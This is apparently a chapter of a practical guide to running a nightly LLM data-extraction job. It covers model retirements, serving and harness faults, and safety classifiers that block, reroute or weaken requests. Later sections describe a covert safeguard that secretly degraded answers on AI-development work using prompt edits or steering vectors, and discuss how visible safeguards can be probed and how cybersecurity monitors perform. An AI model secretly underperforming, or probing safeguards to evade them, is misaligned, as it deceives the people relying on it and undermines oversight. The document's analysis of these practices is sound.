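| DeepSeek | Varies | In the latest case, go to a newer model for a time | V4 Flash: retirement and rerouting on 10 September 2026 |

Anthropic also gives each current model an earliest possible retirement date, typically a year after release. For Claude Haiku 4.5 this was 15 October 2026, so its users could receive their 60 days' notice at any time. These dates cover only platforms Anthropic operates, and Amazon Bedrock sets its own. Google's two services can also list different dates. A developer pointed out in the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* that the Gemini API listed no shutdown date for that model, while Google's cloud platform listed 20 October 2026. The group has to check the dates for the service it pays for.

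OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. It also allows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although neither looks like a specialised variant. In *Clarification needed*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after the dated snapshot behind it was shut down. OpenAI's schedule lists the same shutdown date for both, so an alias doesn't always protect a program from a retirement.

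Google can redirect a stable model name to a different model about two months after release. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, and according to its changelog of 8 October, requests for that model now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Google warns that Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks and advises developers to review their output limits and timeouts. It also warns of breaking changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the replacement lacks the old sampling settings and does not accept prefilled replies. A program that relies on either could stop working even though Google redirects its requests.

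Whether an error or a reroute is better depends on the job. The owner of a public chatbot may prefer an untested model to a weekend of errors. The nightly job can wait. A 404 error would leave the group without new records until someone changed a line of code, but a reroute would give it 2,000 records from a model it had never tested.

### DeepSeek's plan to redirect V4 Pro

DeepSeek came close to doing this with its strongest model. On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash and announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for the larger V4 Pro to the new model, at the new model's lower price. This would last until V4.1 Pro came out, and DeepSeek gave no date for that release. The finished version of V4 Pro was then four weeks old. DeepSeek's reason, TechNode (2026) reported, was that V4.1 Flash had beaten V4 Pro on performance, cost, speed and completion time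 in internal and external tests.

The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) gathered developers' objections to the change. One had validated a workflow on V4 Pro and did not want to start testing V4.1 Flash in production. Another ran education software and had to repeat a content-safety review at every upgrade, because how closely the model followed safety instructions changed with each version. The blog acknowledged that output would cost roughly a third as much and that rerouting requests is less disruptive than returning an error.

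DeepSeek's own scores partly support the objectors. V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro by 90.6 to 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, V4 Pro had scored 42.7 without tools, while V4.1 Flash scored 36.8, or 39.1 on the text-only questions. A developer whose work resembled the exam could have ended up with a worse model, even though the new one did better on most of the published tests.

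DeepSeek then dropped the plan, citing "user demand" in its changelog, where it also wrote that V4 Pro would stay available after 14 September with billing unchanged. Yotta Labs (2026) also reports that DeepSeek cancelled the redirection before it began. However, DeepSeek did retire the smaller V4 Flash on the day it released the new model, and sent V4 Flash users' requests there. Anyone who read only the launch announcement would be wrong about which model handles requests for "deepseek-v4-pro". The group should check the current changelog before it acts on a notice, and again on the day the change is due.

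### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A government order can force a model offline faster than any retirement policy allows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the company received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic announced that it would disable the model for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026) because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other widely available models kept running.

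The Commerce Secretary confirmed that the government lifted the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Access returned on 1 July, and the large cloud platforms were to follow. A nightly job that depended on Fable 5 would have missed 19 nights.

The model also came back with a stricter safety classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifier to block the technique that prompted the order, a way of getting Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. A developer who had tested Fable 5 in June therefore needed to test it again in July, at least on programming work, even though its name had not changed.

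Anthropic says that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in the report that led to the order. If that is right, a developer could not have used the models' capabilities to predict which one the government would restrict. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and objected that acting after a release disrupts customers everywhere.

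In August the administration reportedly finalised a framework for the most advanced models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as "voluntary" in name only. The government has not published the framework, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that even the list of covered models is unclear. A developer therefore can't look up whether a given model is at risk.

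The group can still lower its exposure by using a less powerful model. The most powerful models are the ones that attract this kind of attention, and a job that copies participant counts out of abstracts probably doesn't need one. The group can also test a second model, preferably from another provider, so that it has measured a replacement before it needs one.

### Moving to a new version

Providers retire models so quickly that the group should expect to migrate about once a year, and more often on the Gemini API. The first step is to find every program that uses the old model. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies a program to the provider. OpenAI's list of models has an optional "shutdown_date" field, which the nightly job could read on every run and report to the group.

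The group should keep its prompts and test cases in its own files. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation service and its service for storing reusable prompts. A customer who relied on these services to check a replacement for GPT-5 would have lost them 11 days before the model was shut down.

Next, the group runs its labelled abstracts through both versions. It should retest the old one instead of reusing last year's score, because something else may have changed since. The new version may also need different instructions, which the group should tune on separate abstracts. A newer model can be worse at a particular task. In a reply to *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer complained that only one preview model, which Google was retiring, had done a simple task reliably, and that Gemini 3 Flash hallucinated on it 90% of the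 time. This is one person's account, and a better prompt might have helped, but the group's own test would reveal this sort of problem, while a public benchmark would not.

The comparison has to measure the right thing. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In its first edition, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

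Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the first test was prime. By their account, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the scores reflected a change in the default answer. In the coding test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers left them in when they tried to run it. The critics were right that this did not show a loss of ability, but a program that expected bare code would have broken in June. The research group should record separately whether a reply has the right form and whether its facts are correct, because a few lines of code can fix a formatting problem.

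After the labelled test, the group can run both versions side by side on real work. For a week or two, it sends each night's 2,000 abstracts to both versions, stores only the old version's records in the database and compares the two sets. Suppose each version gets 98% of records right and they make their mistakes on different abstracts. They will disagree on about 80 records a night, and one version will be wrong in each. A random sample of 80 records would contain only one or two of the old version's errors, so a person will find far more errors by reading the disagreements.

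Only the labelled set can reveal mistakes that both versions make, because those mistakes produce no disagreement. Some disagreements also come from ordinary variation between runs, so the group should send one night's abstracts to the old version twice. If its two runs differ on 30 records, and the old and new versions differ on 90, roughly 60 of those differences come from the change of version. The comparison works best on fields such as the participant count, because two correct descriptions of the main result rarely use the same words.

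The group then moves the real work to the new version in stages, perhaps 5% of abstracts for a few nights, then 25%, then all of them. The first stage catches major faults. If the new version fails to return a usable record for 5% of abstracts, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 abstracts is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. The first stage cannot catch a small loss of accuracy, since a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% adds only about two errors per 100 records. The group should choose each abstract's version by a fixed rule, such as the last digits of its identification number, so that a retry goes to the same version.

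The group stores the model name and the matching instructions in a settings file, so that one edit restores the previous version of both. It also writes the model version into every database row, so that it can delete and redo the new version's records if they turn out badly. If the share of studies marked as randomised jumps in January, researchers can use this label to check whether the jump came from a change in medicine or a change of model.

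The group can return to the old version only while the provider still runs it. With 60 days' notice, the group could spend two weeks on the labelled test, two on the side-by-side comparison and two on the staged switch, leaving about two and a half weeks to switch back. On the Gemini API, the group would do better to start when a successor appears. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026 and began rerouting requests for its predecessor on 8 October, so developers who started at once had five weeks.

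### Serving faults behind fixed weights

Pinning a snapshot fixes the weights, but the provider often changes the software and hardware that run them. The three faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 all arose in that software and hardware, and Anthropic published an unusually detailed postmortem on how they happened.

The misrouting began on 5 August, while Anthropic was preparing servers for inputs of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If the research group's job had run in that hour, about 320 of its 2,000 abstracts would have gone to the wrong servers. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on its own platforms and Google's on 16 September, but had not yet finished on Amazon's.

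About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. This can be much higher than the percentage of requests misrouted because each person sends many messages.

The corrupted output started on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that use Google's TPU chips. A change meant to speed up token generation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. This produced the stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A one-line check in the nightly job could catch a Thai letter in the "treatment" field, but it would miss a wrong digit in the participant count, if the fault ever produced one.

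The third fault was in the top-k operation, which finds the k most probable next tokens. These models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads each across tens of chips or more, and the probabilities for the next token end up on different chips. Sorting them all exactly is slow, so Anthropic used an approximate version that finds the most likely tokens quickly but may make small mistakes among the least likely ones, which should hardly affect quality.

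The problem began with an earlier fault in the same code. The model computed probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the chip's processor works natively at 32 bits. Google's compiler, XLA, which turns the program into instructions for the chip, was allowed to convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could then identify different ones, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the list. In December 2024 Anthropic patched the case it had noticed, which occurred at temperature zero. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to fix the cause and removed the patch.

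Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching problems. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic then switched to an exact search, which by that time added little overhead. The fix could also change results slightly, because it altered which tokens fell just inside the cut-off, and the company advised that in rare cases users might want to adjust their settings. The behaviour of a pinned model therefore changed when the fault appeared and possibly again when Anthropic fixed it.

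The faults also differed by platform. The corrupted output and the top-k fault affected Anthropic's own API but not the versions sold through Amazon and Google, while some misrouting occurred on all three. Two developers who had pinned the same model on different platforms could therefore have disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

### Changes in the harness

The three changes Anthropic described in its April 2026 postmortem were in the harness, while the API and the serving system worked normally. A developer who had pinned Claude Opus 4.6 and called it through the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, could have received worse results from the same model.

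Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because Opus 4.6, at high effort, sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Users could change the setting back, and Anthropic added notices to tell them so, but most kept the new default. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April. Claude Code sends the effort level as an ordinary API parameter, so programs that call the API directly can set it themselves.

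The bug that discarded reasoning came from an attempt to save money and time. The API clears a conversation from its cache after a period of inactivity and must process the whole text again when the user returns, so Anthropic decided to shorten the text at that point by deleting the model's old reasoning. The bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The conversation still showed what the model had done but steadily lost the reasoning behind it, so the model began to repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the text from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

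Anthropic added the length instruction when it released Opus 4.7, a wordy model. As well as limiting text between tool calls, it limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Together with other changes to the instructions, it made the model write worse code, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

### Why the tests missed these faults

In both cases Anthropic was running tests, and users noticed the problem first. One reason is that a small rise in the error rate takes a very large sample to detect. Suppose the nightly job normally gets 2% of records wrong, and a misrouted request has a 10% chance of error. When the router misdirects 0.8% of requests, the overall error rate rises to 2.064%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the group would need about 760,000 labelled records from before the fault and as many from during it to detect the difference reliably. At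 16% misrouting the rate would be 3.28%, and about 2,500 records from each period would be enough, but those from during the fault would have to come from the hour when misrouting was that high.

Anthropic's evaluations were also not strict enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss a fault that affects a few earlier tokens. The company admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the symptoms varied so much between platforms that they did not seem to have a common cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but at first nobody connected them with a routine load-balancing change.

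In 2026 the main problem was that the tests did not match how customers used the product. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which automated tests rarely include. It passed several code reviews by people and machines. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The length instruction passed several weeks of testing because the chosen evaluations did not measure what it damaged. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed the instructions one line at a time and used a broader set of tests.

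The effort setting is a different case. Anthropic's internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and the company judged the gain in speed worth it. The measurement may have been fair, but many users had other priorities. Even when a provider measures a loss in quality accurately, only the customer knows how much loss is acceptable for the job.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the systems that serve customers. Those measures would do little about a fault in Claude Code. In April 2026 it promised to have more staff use the exact public version, test every change to the instructions on each model, and release risky changes gradually. Both sets of measures are sensible, but the next fault may arise somewhere that neither covers, so the group needs its own records.

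### What a developer can fix and log

A developer who leaves a setting at its default lets the provider choose it, and the provider may later change it. Developers should send every setting they care about with each request, and save enough information with each output to reconstruct how the model produced it.

| Item | What to fix | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The snapshot name | The name requested and the name in the reply |
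| API | A dated version, where the provider offers one | That version |
| Reasoning effort | An explicit level | The level and the number of tokens used |
| Length | An output limit with room to spare | The reason the text ended |
| Instructions | One saved copy for each model | An identifier for that copy |
| Harness | An exact release, with automatic updates off | The release number |
| Service | One platform, such as the provider's own API or a cloud host | The platform, the time and any backend fingerprint |

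Developers are losing control over some sampling settings. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a program sends them. Earlier versions of the API still accept them for older models, but reject any value other than the default for Claude 4.7 and later. Google deprecated the same settings in July. The group can pin an older API version to keep a temperature of zero on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only until Anthropic retires that model.

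Turning off a harness's updates also blocks bug fixes. A group that froze Claude Code in late March would have kept the reasoning bug after Anthropic fixed it. It is better to treat a new release of the harness like a new model version and run the labelled abstracts through it before adopting it.

The provider still controls the router, the batch size, the sampling code and the safety classifier, but logs can give early signs of trouble there. A log of how many tokens came from the cache would have shown a drop when the reasoning bug began, even if the answers looked normal. Sudden changes in reply length, speed or cost are also worth investigating. None of these changes proves that the answers got worse, and checking from outside whether the model itself has changed takes separate tests.

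The logs are most useful after a provider admits a fault. Suppose the group had used Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API in the summer of 2025. According to the postmortem, the corrupted output occurred between 25 August and 2 September, when the group would have processed 18,000 records over nine nights. Because each row stores the model, platform and time, the group could select those records and rerun them the same day.

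## Requests that a provider blocks, reroutes or weakens

Misrouted requests and harness bugs are accidents, but providers also treat some requests differently on purpose, usually because a safety classifier has flagged the subject. They don't always tell the caller. For example, the nightly job can send an abstract about a vaccine and one about knee surgery in the same minute, with the same instructions and model name, and get a record for only one of them.

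### Four responses to a flagged request

A provider that flags a request can return an error or a refusal, pass the request to another model, or answer with a weakened version of the requested model.

| Response | What the caller receives | How the caller can tell | Where a provider has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | An error code and no answer | The code | OpenAI's API, for suspicious cybersecurity activity |
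| Refusal | A successful reply that gives a reason for stopping | The reason and its category | Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's API |
| Another model | A normal answer from a second model | A notice, or the model name in the reply or the logs | Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, ChatGPT, OpenAI's Codex |
| Hidden weakening | A normal-looking answer of lower quality | Nothing in the reply | Fable 5 at launch, for some AI development work |

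The error is the easiest for the research group to handle, because any competent program detects it. A refusal also leaves a gap in the database, but the program has to check for refusals. An answer from another model fills the row, and the group can find such records later only if it saved the model name with each one. A weakened answer fills the row under the expected model name, so the group would have to reread the abstract to find the mistake.

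Missing records can also mislead people, because classifiers block requests by subject. Suppose 60 of the night's 2,000 abstracts concern viruses and a classifier blocks 40 of those. The job has lost only 2% of its records, but a researcher who searches the database for antiviral drugs will find only a third of the new studies and may assume there are no others. The group should count blocked requests separately for each subject.

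### One model name, several behaviours

Since its launch on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 has had many behaviours that apply only to certain subjects, accounts, interfaces or kinds of input.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. It accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model quickly, and at first most requests about biology or chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A job that reads biomedical abstracts could have had most of its requests rerouted. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the safeguards still catch a large fraction of the biology queries that could serve either medicine or weapons, in fields such as virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 or its successor,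 Fable 5.1, for professional biology research.

Rerouting affects how developers should read benchmark scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as its unrestricted version where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. A developer who picks Fable 5 for its overall benchmark results and then uses it for virology may be relying on the wrong scores. Flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so a user who selects Fable 5 may get answers from any of three models.

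The handling of a flagged request also depends on the interface. Anthropic's apps automatically send the request to an Opus model and show the user a notice. The API refuses the same request unless the developer has set up a fallback. A developer who gets a good answer in the app and copies the prompt into a program can therefore get no answer there. The August update also reached Anthropic's own services before those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so for a while an abstract could pass on one platform and fail on another.

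Some differences depend on who sends the request. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, but Anthropic offers it to vetted organisations with some of the safeguards removed. OpenAI runs a similar programme for security work, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says an approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product. The model an alias points to can depend on that approval, so two customers can send identical requests to the same alias and, by design, reach different models.

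Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. Someone can ask a harmless question about a folder and get a refusal because of one document in it. The research group controls its instructions but not the abstracts, so it can keep sensitive subjects out of its requests only by leaving out papers. After a flagged request switches a conversation to Opus, Anthropic's apps stay on Opus until the user changes back. The safeguard may then trigger again because the flagged request is still part of the conversation.

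### Rerouting in ChatGPT

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that could move messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the software developer Willison (2025) that the router handled each message separately, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

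ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models, The Decoder reported, and few people would think to ask. The Decoder also described one user's analysis, which found that the router sent harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". One person's tests cannot show how often this happened across ChatGPT, but they suggest that the router reacted to much more than emergencies. Critics found the rerouting patronising, and some objected that OpenAI had blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

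OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to the company's reasoning models. By October, OpenAI had changed this and would send many of them to GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster. The same document describes an age check under which ChatGPT gives the more restricted under-18 version to anyone whose age it cannot estimate with confidence, so behaviour depends on the account as well as the message.

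OpenAI may have had a decent reason not to tell users when it switched models, since a technical notice could be unwelcome in the middle of a conversation about suicide. That reason is much weaker for someone using ChatGPT to develop a prompt, who may be testing a model other than the one they selected. The API may behave differently from both.

### Rerouting in Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for its programming agent, Codex, and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automatic monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. The checks applied to whole accounts, so a flagged developer's ordinary work could go to GPT-5.2 too. OpenAI planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases.

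OpenAI started rerouting requests before most of the notices were in place. It had added a message to a test version of Codex's command-line program and promised to extend it to the other versions within days. Until then, users had to check the logs. On 12 February, *Ask HN* (2026), a post by a paying customer on the forum Hacker News, described Codex becoming much slower in the afternoon and feeling different. The customer turned on detailed logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field. A later comment said the rerouting had come back even though the customer had verified their identity, which was supposed to restore access.

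OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asked users to report mistakes, but it did not say how many there had been. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a developer complained that the company was locking people out with "false triggers about cybersecurity".

OpenAI had disclosed the policy, and the model name was in the log. But for anyone who didn't read the log, this was a silent substitution, an answer from a different or altered model with no notice to the caller. The customer on Hacker News noticed because they were watching when the program slowed down. Nobody is watching the nightly job at 3 a.m., and a slow run would probably seem to be caused by a busy server.

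### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When a second model answers, the caller can at least find its name somewhere. Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that would have left no such trace. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the details of this safeguard were in a single paragraph of the 319-page system card.

The safeguard applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. The company worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. It also noted that its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

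Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, preserves it. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would keep answering instead of handing the request to another model. Anthropic listed three kinds of method for making the answers less effective:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
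- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaves most of the original model alone.

A provider can do any of these things without changing the model's name. It could keep a promise of fixed weights and still alter the answers with an edited prompt or a steering vector. Pinning the model would not protect a developer from such changes.

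Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to the original text quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations, and their total traffic was average, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their requests. Large AI developers probably send more traffic than average, which would lower that share. Even so, a few customers would have had a serious problem while the typical customer noticed nothing.

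### The backlash and the reversal

Open-source researchers began objecting within hours of the launch, and so did AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. One of their two complaints was about the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the safeguard would hamper people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

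The other complaint, and the more important one for developers, was about secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Lambert asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did for biology. He said a model that gets less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned".

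Anthropic backed down almost immediately. By 11 June it had announced that it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal, and had revised the system card to match. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The government order that took the model offline came a day later.

The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Lambert credited Anthropic with acting quickly but thought it had not fully repaired trust. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the LessWrong version of the thezvi post, is more sympathetic to the restriction. It accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from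 building frontier models with Fable 5, and treats the hiding as a serious mistake that the company fixed within 48 hours.

### The argument over hiding a safeguard

According to Anthropic's explanation, which Willison reproduced, people can probe a visible safeguard because every block reveals something about where the boundary lies. The provider therefore has to spend time making it robust. A hidden safeguard reveals less, so the provider can aim it at a smaller set of requests and release it sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

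This argument is reasonable but incomplete. A classifier with wide margins does catch more innocent people, as Fable 5's biology safeguard did at launch. If only the number of false positives mattered, hiding might well be the better choice.

Critics replied that some false positives do more harm than others. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov argued that a user who sees a wrong refusal can work around it, for instance by giving the work to another model. But when an answer is secretly weakened, the user can't tell whether the cause is the provider, a hard problem or a badly written prompt. The user is likely to blame the prompt, and still pays full price for the answer.

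Suppose a provider hid a biology safeguard in this way. A visible classifier might wrongly flag 50 of the research group's records in a month, and a hidden one only 5. The group could send the 50 to another model in a few minutes. To find the 5, it would have to check all 60,000 of the month's records against their abstracts, which would take 5,000 hours at five minutes each, so in practice it would leave the errors in the database. The group would therefore be better off with the visible safeguard, even though it makes ten times as many mistakes.

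Hiding a safeguard also makes it harder for the provider to find mistakes. Anthropic now asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so a hidden safeguard would produce few complaints even if it worked badly. mkotlikov points out that the 0.03% estimate measured how often the safeguard would act, not how often it would act on the wrong person. Outsiders had no way to check either rate.

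Anthropic disclosed the safeguard's existence, which a provider with something to hide would not have done. But a general disclosure gives users reason to doubt every disappointing answer in the subject area, including the great majority that no safeguard has touched. An AI researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 on 9 June had a new possible explanation and no easy way to test it. The critics have the stronger argument, at least for software that other people build on, because the features that would keep a rival from detecting the safeguard would also hide it from an honest customer.

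### How often classifiers flag harmless requests

Anthropic expected visibility to have a drawback, and its spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. Anthropic has not published a figure for the increase, so nobody outside the company can tell how large it was. Later evidence is mildly encouraging. Anthropic's help page describes the blocked AI development tasks as a narrow set, and lists this category, along with biology and distillation, among those with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

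That ranking affects whether Anthropic charges for a blocked request. When a classifier in one of these three categories stops a request before the model produces any output, Anthropic still charges for it, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for early blocks in other categories, such as cybersecurity. A medical research group therefore pays when a classifier wrongly blocks an abstract, and pays again if a second model reads it.

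Anthropic also reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. It is also an average over all users, so a virology laboratory might see a block in nearly every session and a firm that writes advertising copy might never see one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports measurements of a two-stage monitor's mistakes, though they are easy to misread. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model examines the messages that do. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand. It measured recall, the share of dangerous messages that the monitor caught, and precision, the share of flagged messages that were dangerous.

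| What the monitor checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

On these examples, about 63 of every 100 flagged prompts and 76 of every 100 flagged responses were outside the categories OpenAI wanted to catch. The company had chosen hard cases, including borderline ones and attacks that had fooled an earlier version, and it said it would rather flag harmless messages than miss dangerous ones. The results should be better on everyday traffic, where most requests have nothing to do with hacking.

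Even so, a developer cannot tell from precision how likely a harmless request is to be blocked. That probability is the false-positive rate, and when dangerous requests are rare, it can be low even if precision is also low. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous, and a monitor catches 77.8% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 78 dangerous requests and 999 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 7%, yet 99% of the harmless requests would go through. The 1% is hypothetical because OpenAI's document gives no false-positive rate for real traffic. At that rate, the nightly job would lose 20 abstracts a night.

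*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 hands cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does. Opus 5 also screens requests in two stages, starting with a probe that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious on for a closer look. The lower rate of handovers could mean that the screening makes fewer mistakes, or that the provider applies a looser standard to a less dangerous model.

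The research group can measure its own block rate more easily than it can measure accuracy, because a program can count refusals without knowing the correct answers. The group could send a few hundred old abstracts from each sensitive field. If the provider blocks none of 300 virology abstracts, the group can be 95% confident that the block rate for that field is below 1%. It should repeat the count when the provider announces a change to its classifiers. This method detects only blocks and switches that the provider reveals. To find a hidden weakening, the group would need labelled answers and much larger samples to detect small differences in accuracy.

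### When one user's requests suspend an organisation

A test of this kind is also reliable only if the provider judges each request by its content alone. OpenAI also considers an account's history when it applies its API rules for its most capable cybersecurity models. If suspicious activity in a customer's traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to those models, and requests then fail with error code "cyber_policy".

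A customer can send OpenAI a different code for each of its users in a field called "safety_identifier". If it does, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after warnings and human review. Otherwise, OpenAI may suspend the customer's entire organisation. The rules include a seven-day period, and a customer who wants access back sooner has to contact support.

Suppose a security company sells a chat tool to 400 clients and uses the same OpenAI model every night to sort reports of software flaws. One client starts asking for help with attacks. If the company sends no identifiers with its requests, all 400 clients could lose the tool for a week, and the nightly job would also stop, even though the job itself had not changed. Adding an identifier to each request takes one line of code and would greatly reduce this risk. Some risk would remain, because OpenAI says it is still calibrating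 its systems and they may flag legitimate research and defensive work.

OpenAI checks individual requests, as well as the whole account, for organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. A single request from one of these organisations can fail with the same "cyber_policy" error code, sometimes partway through a reply, so a program that receives the code can't assume that the whole account is suspended. OpenAI's safeguards for the API also differ from those in Codex, so experience with one is a poor guide to the other.

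An average failure rate is a poor measure of the harm from suspensions. A job that loses 10 of its 2,000 records every night and a job that loses one whole week every four years both fail about 0.5% of the time. Someone can redo ten records by hand in the morning. A lost week means 14,000 missing records, and retrying the next night doesn't help while the account is suspended, so the only quick remedy is to switch to another provider's model, one the developer has already tested.

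## Handling refusals and fallback models in code

A tested second model is useful only if the program switches to it at the right moments. When a request fails or the model refuses it, the program has four choices. It can fail closed, meaning it stops and reports an error instead of continuing with a doubtful result. It can also retry the request with the same model, queue it for later, or fall back to another model.

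### Stop, retry, wait or switch

A retry suits a brief fault, such as a timeout or an overloaded server. It rarely helps after a refusal, because the same model will usually refuse the same request again. A queue suits work that can wait, such as the nightly job during an outage. Switching to another model suits work in which a late answer is worthless, such as a live customer chat. Failing closed suits work in which a wrong result does more harm than a missing one. For example, a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations should pass a case it cannot handle to a pharmacist rather than to a model that nobody has tested on prescriptions.

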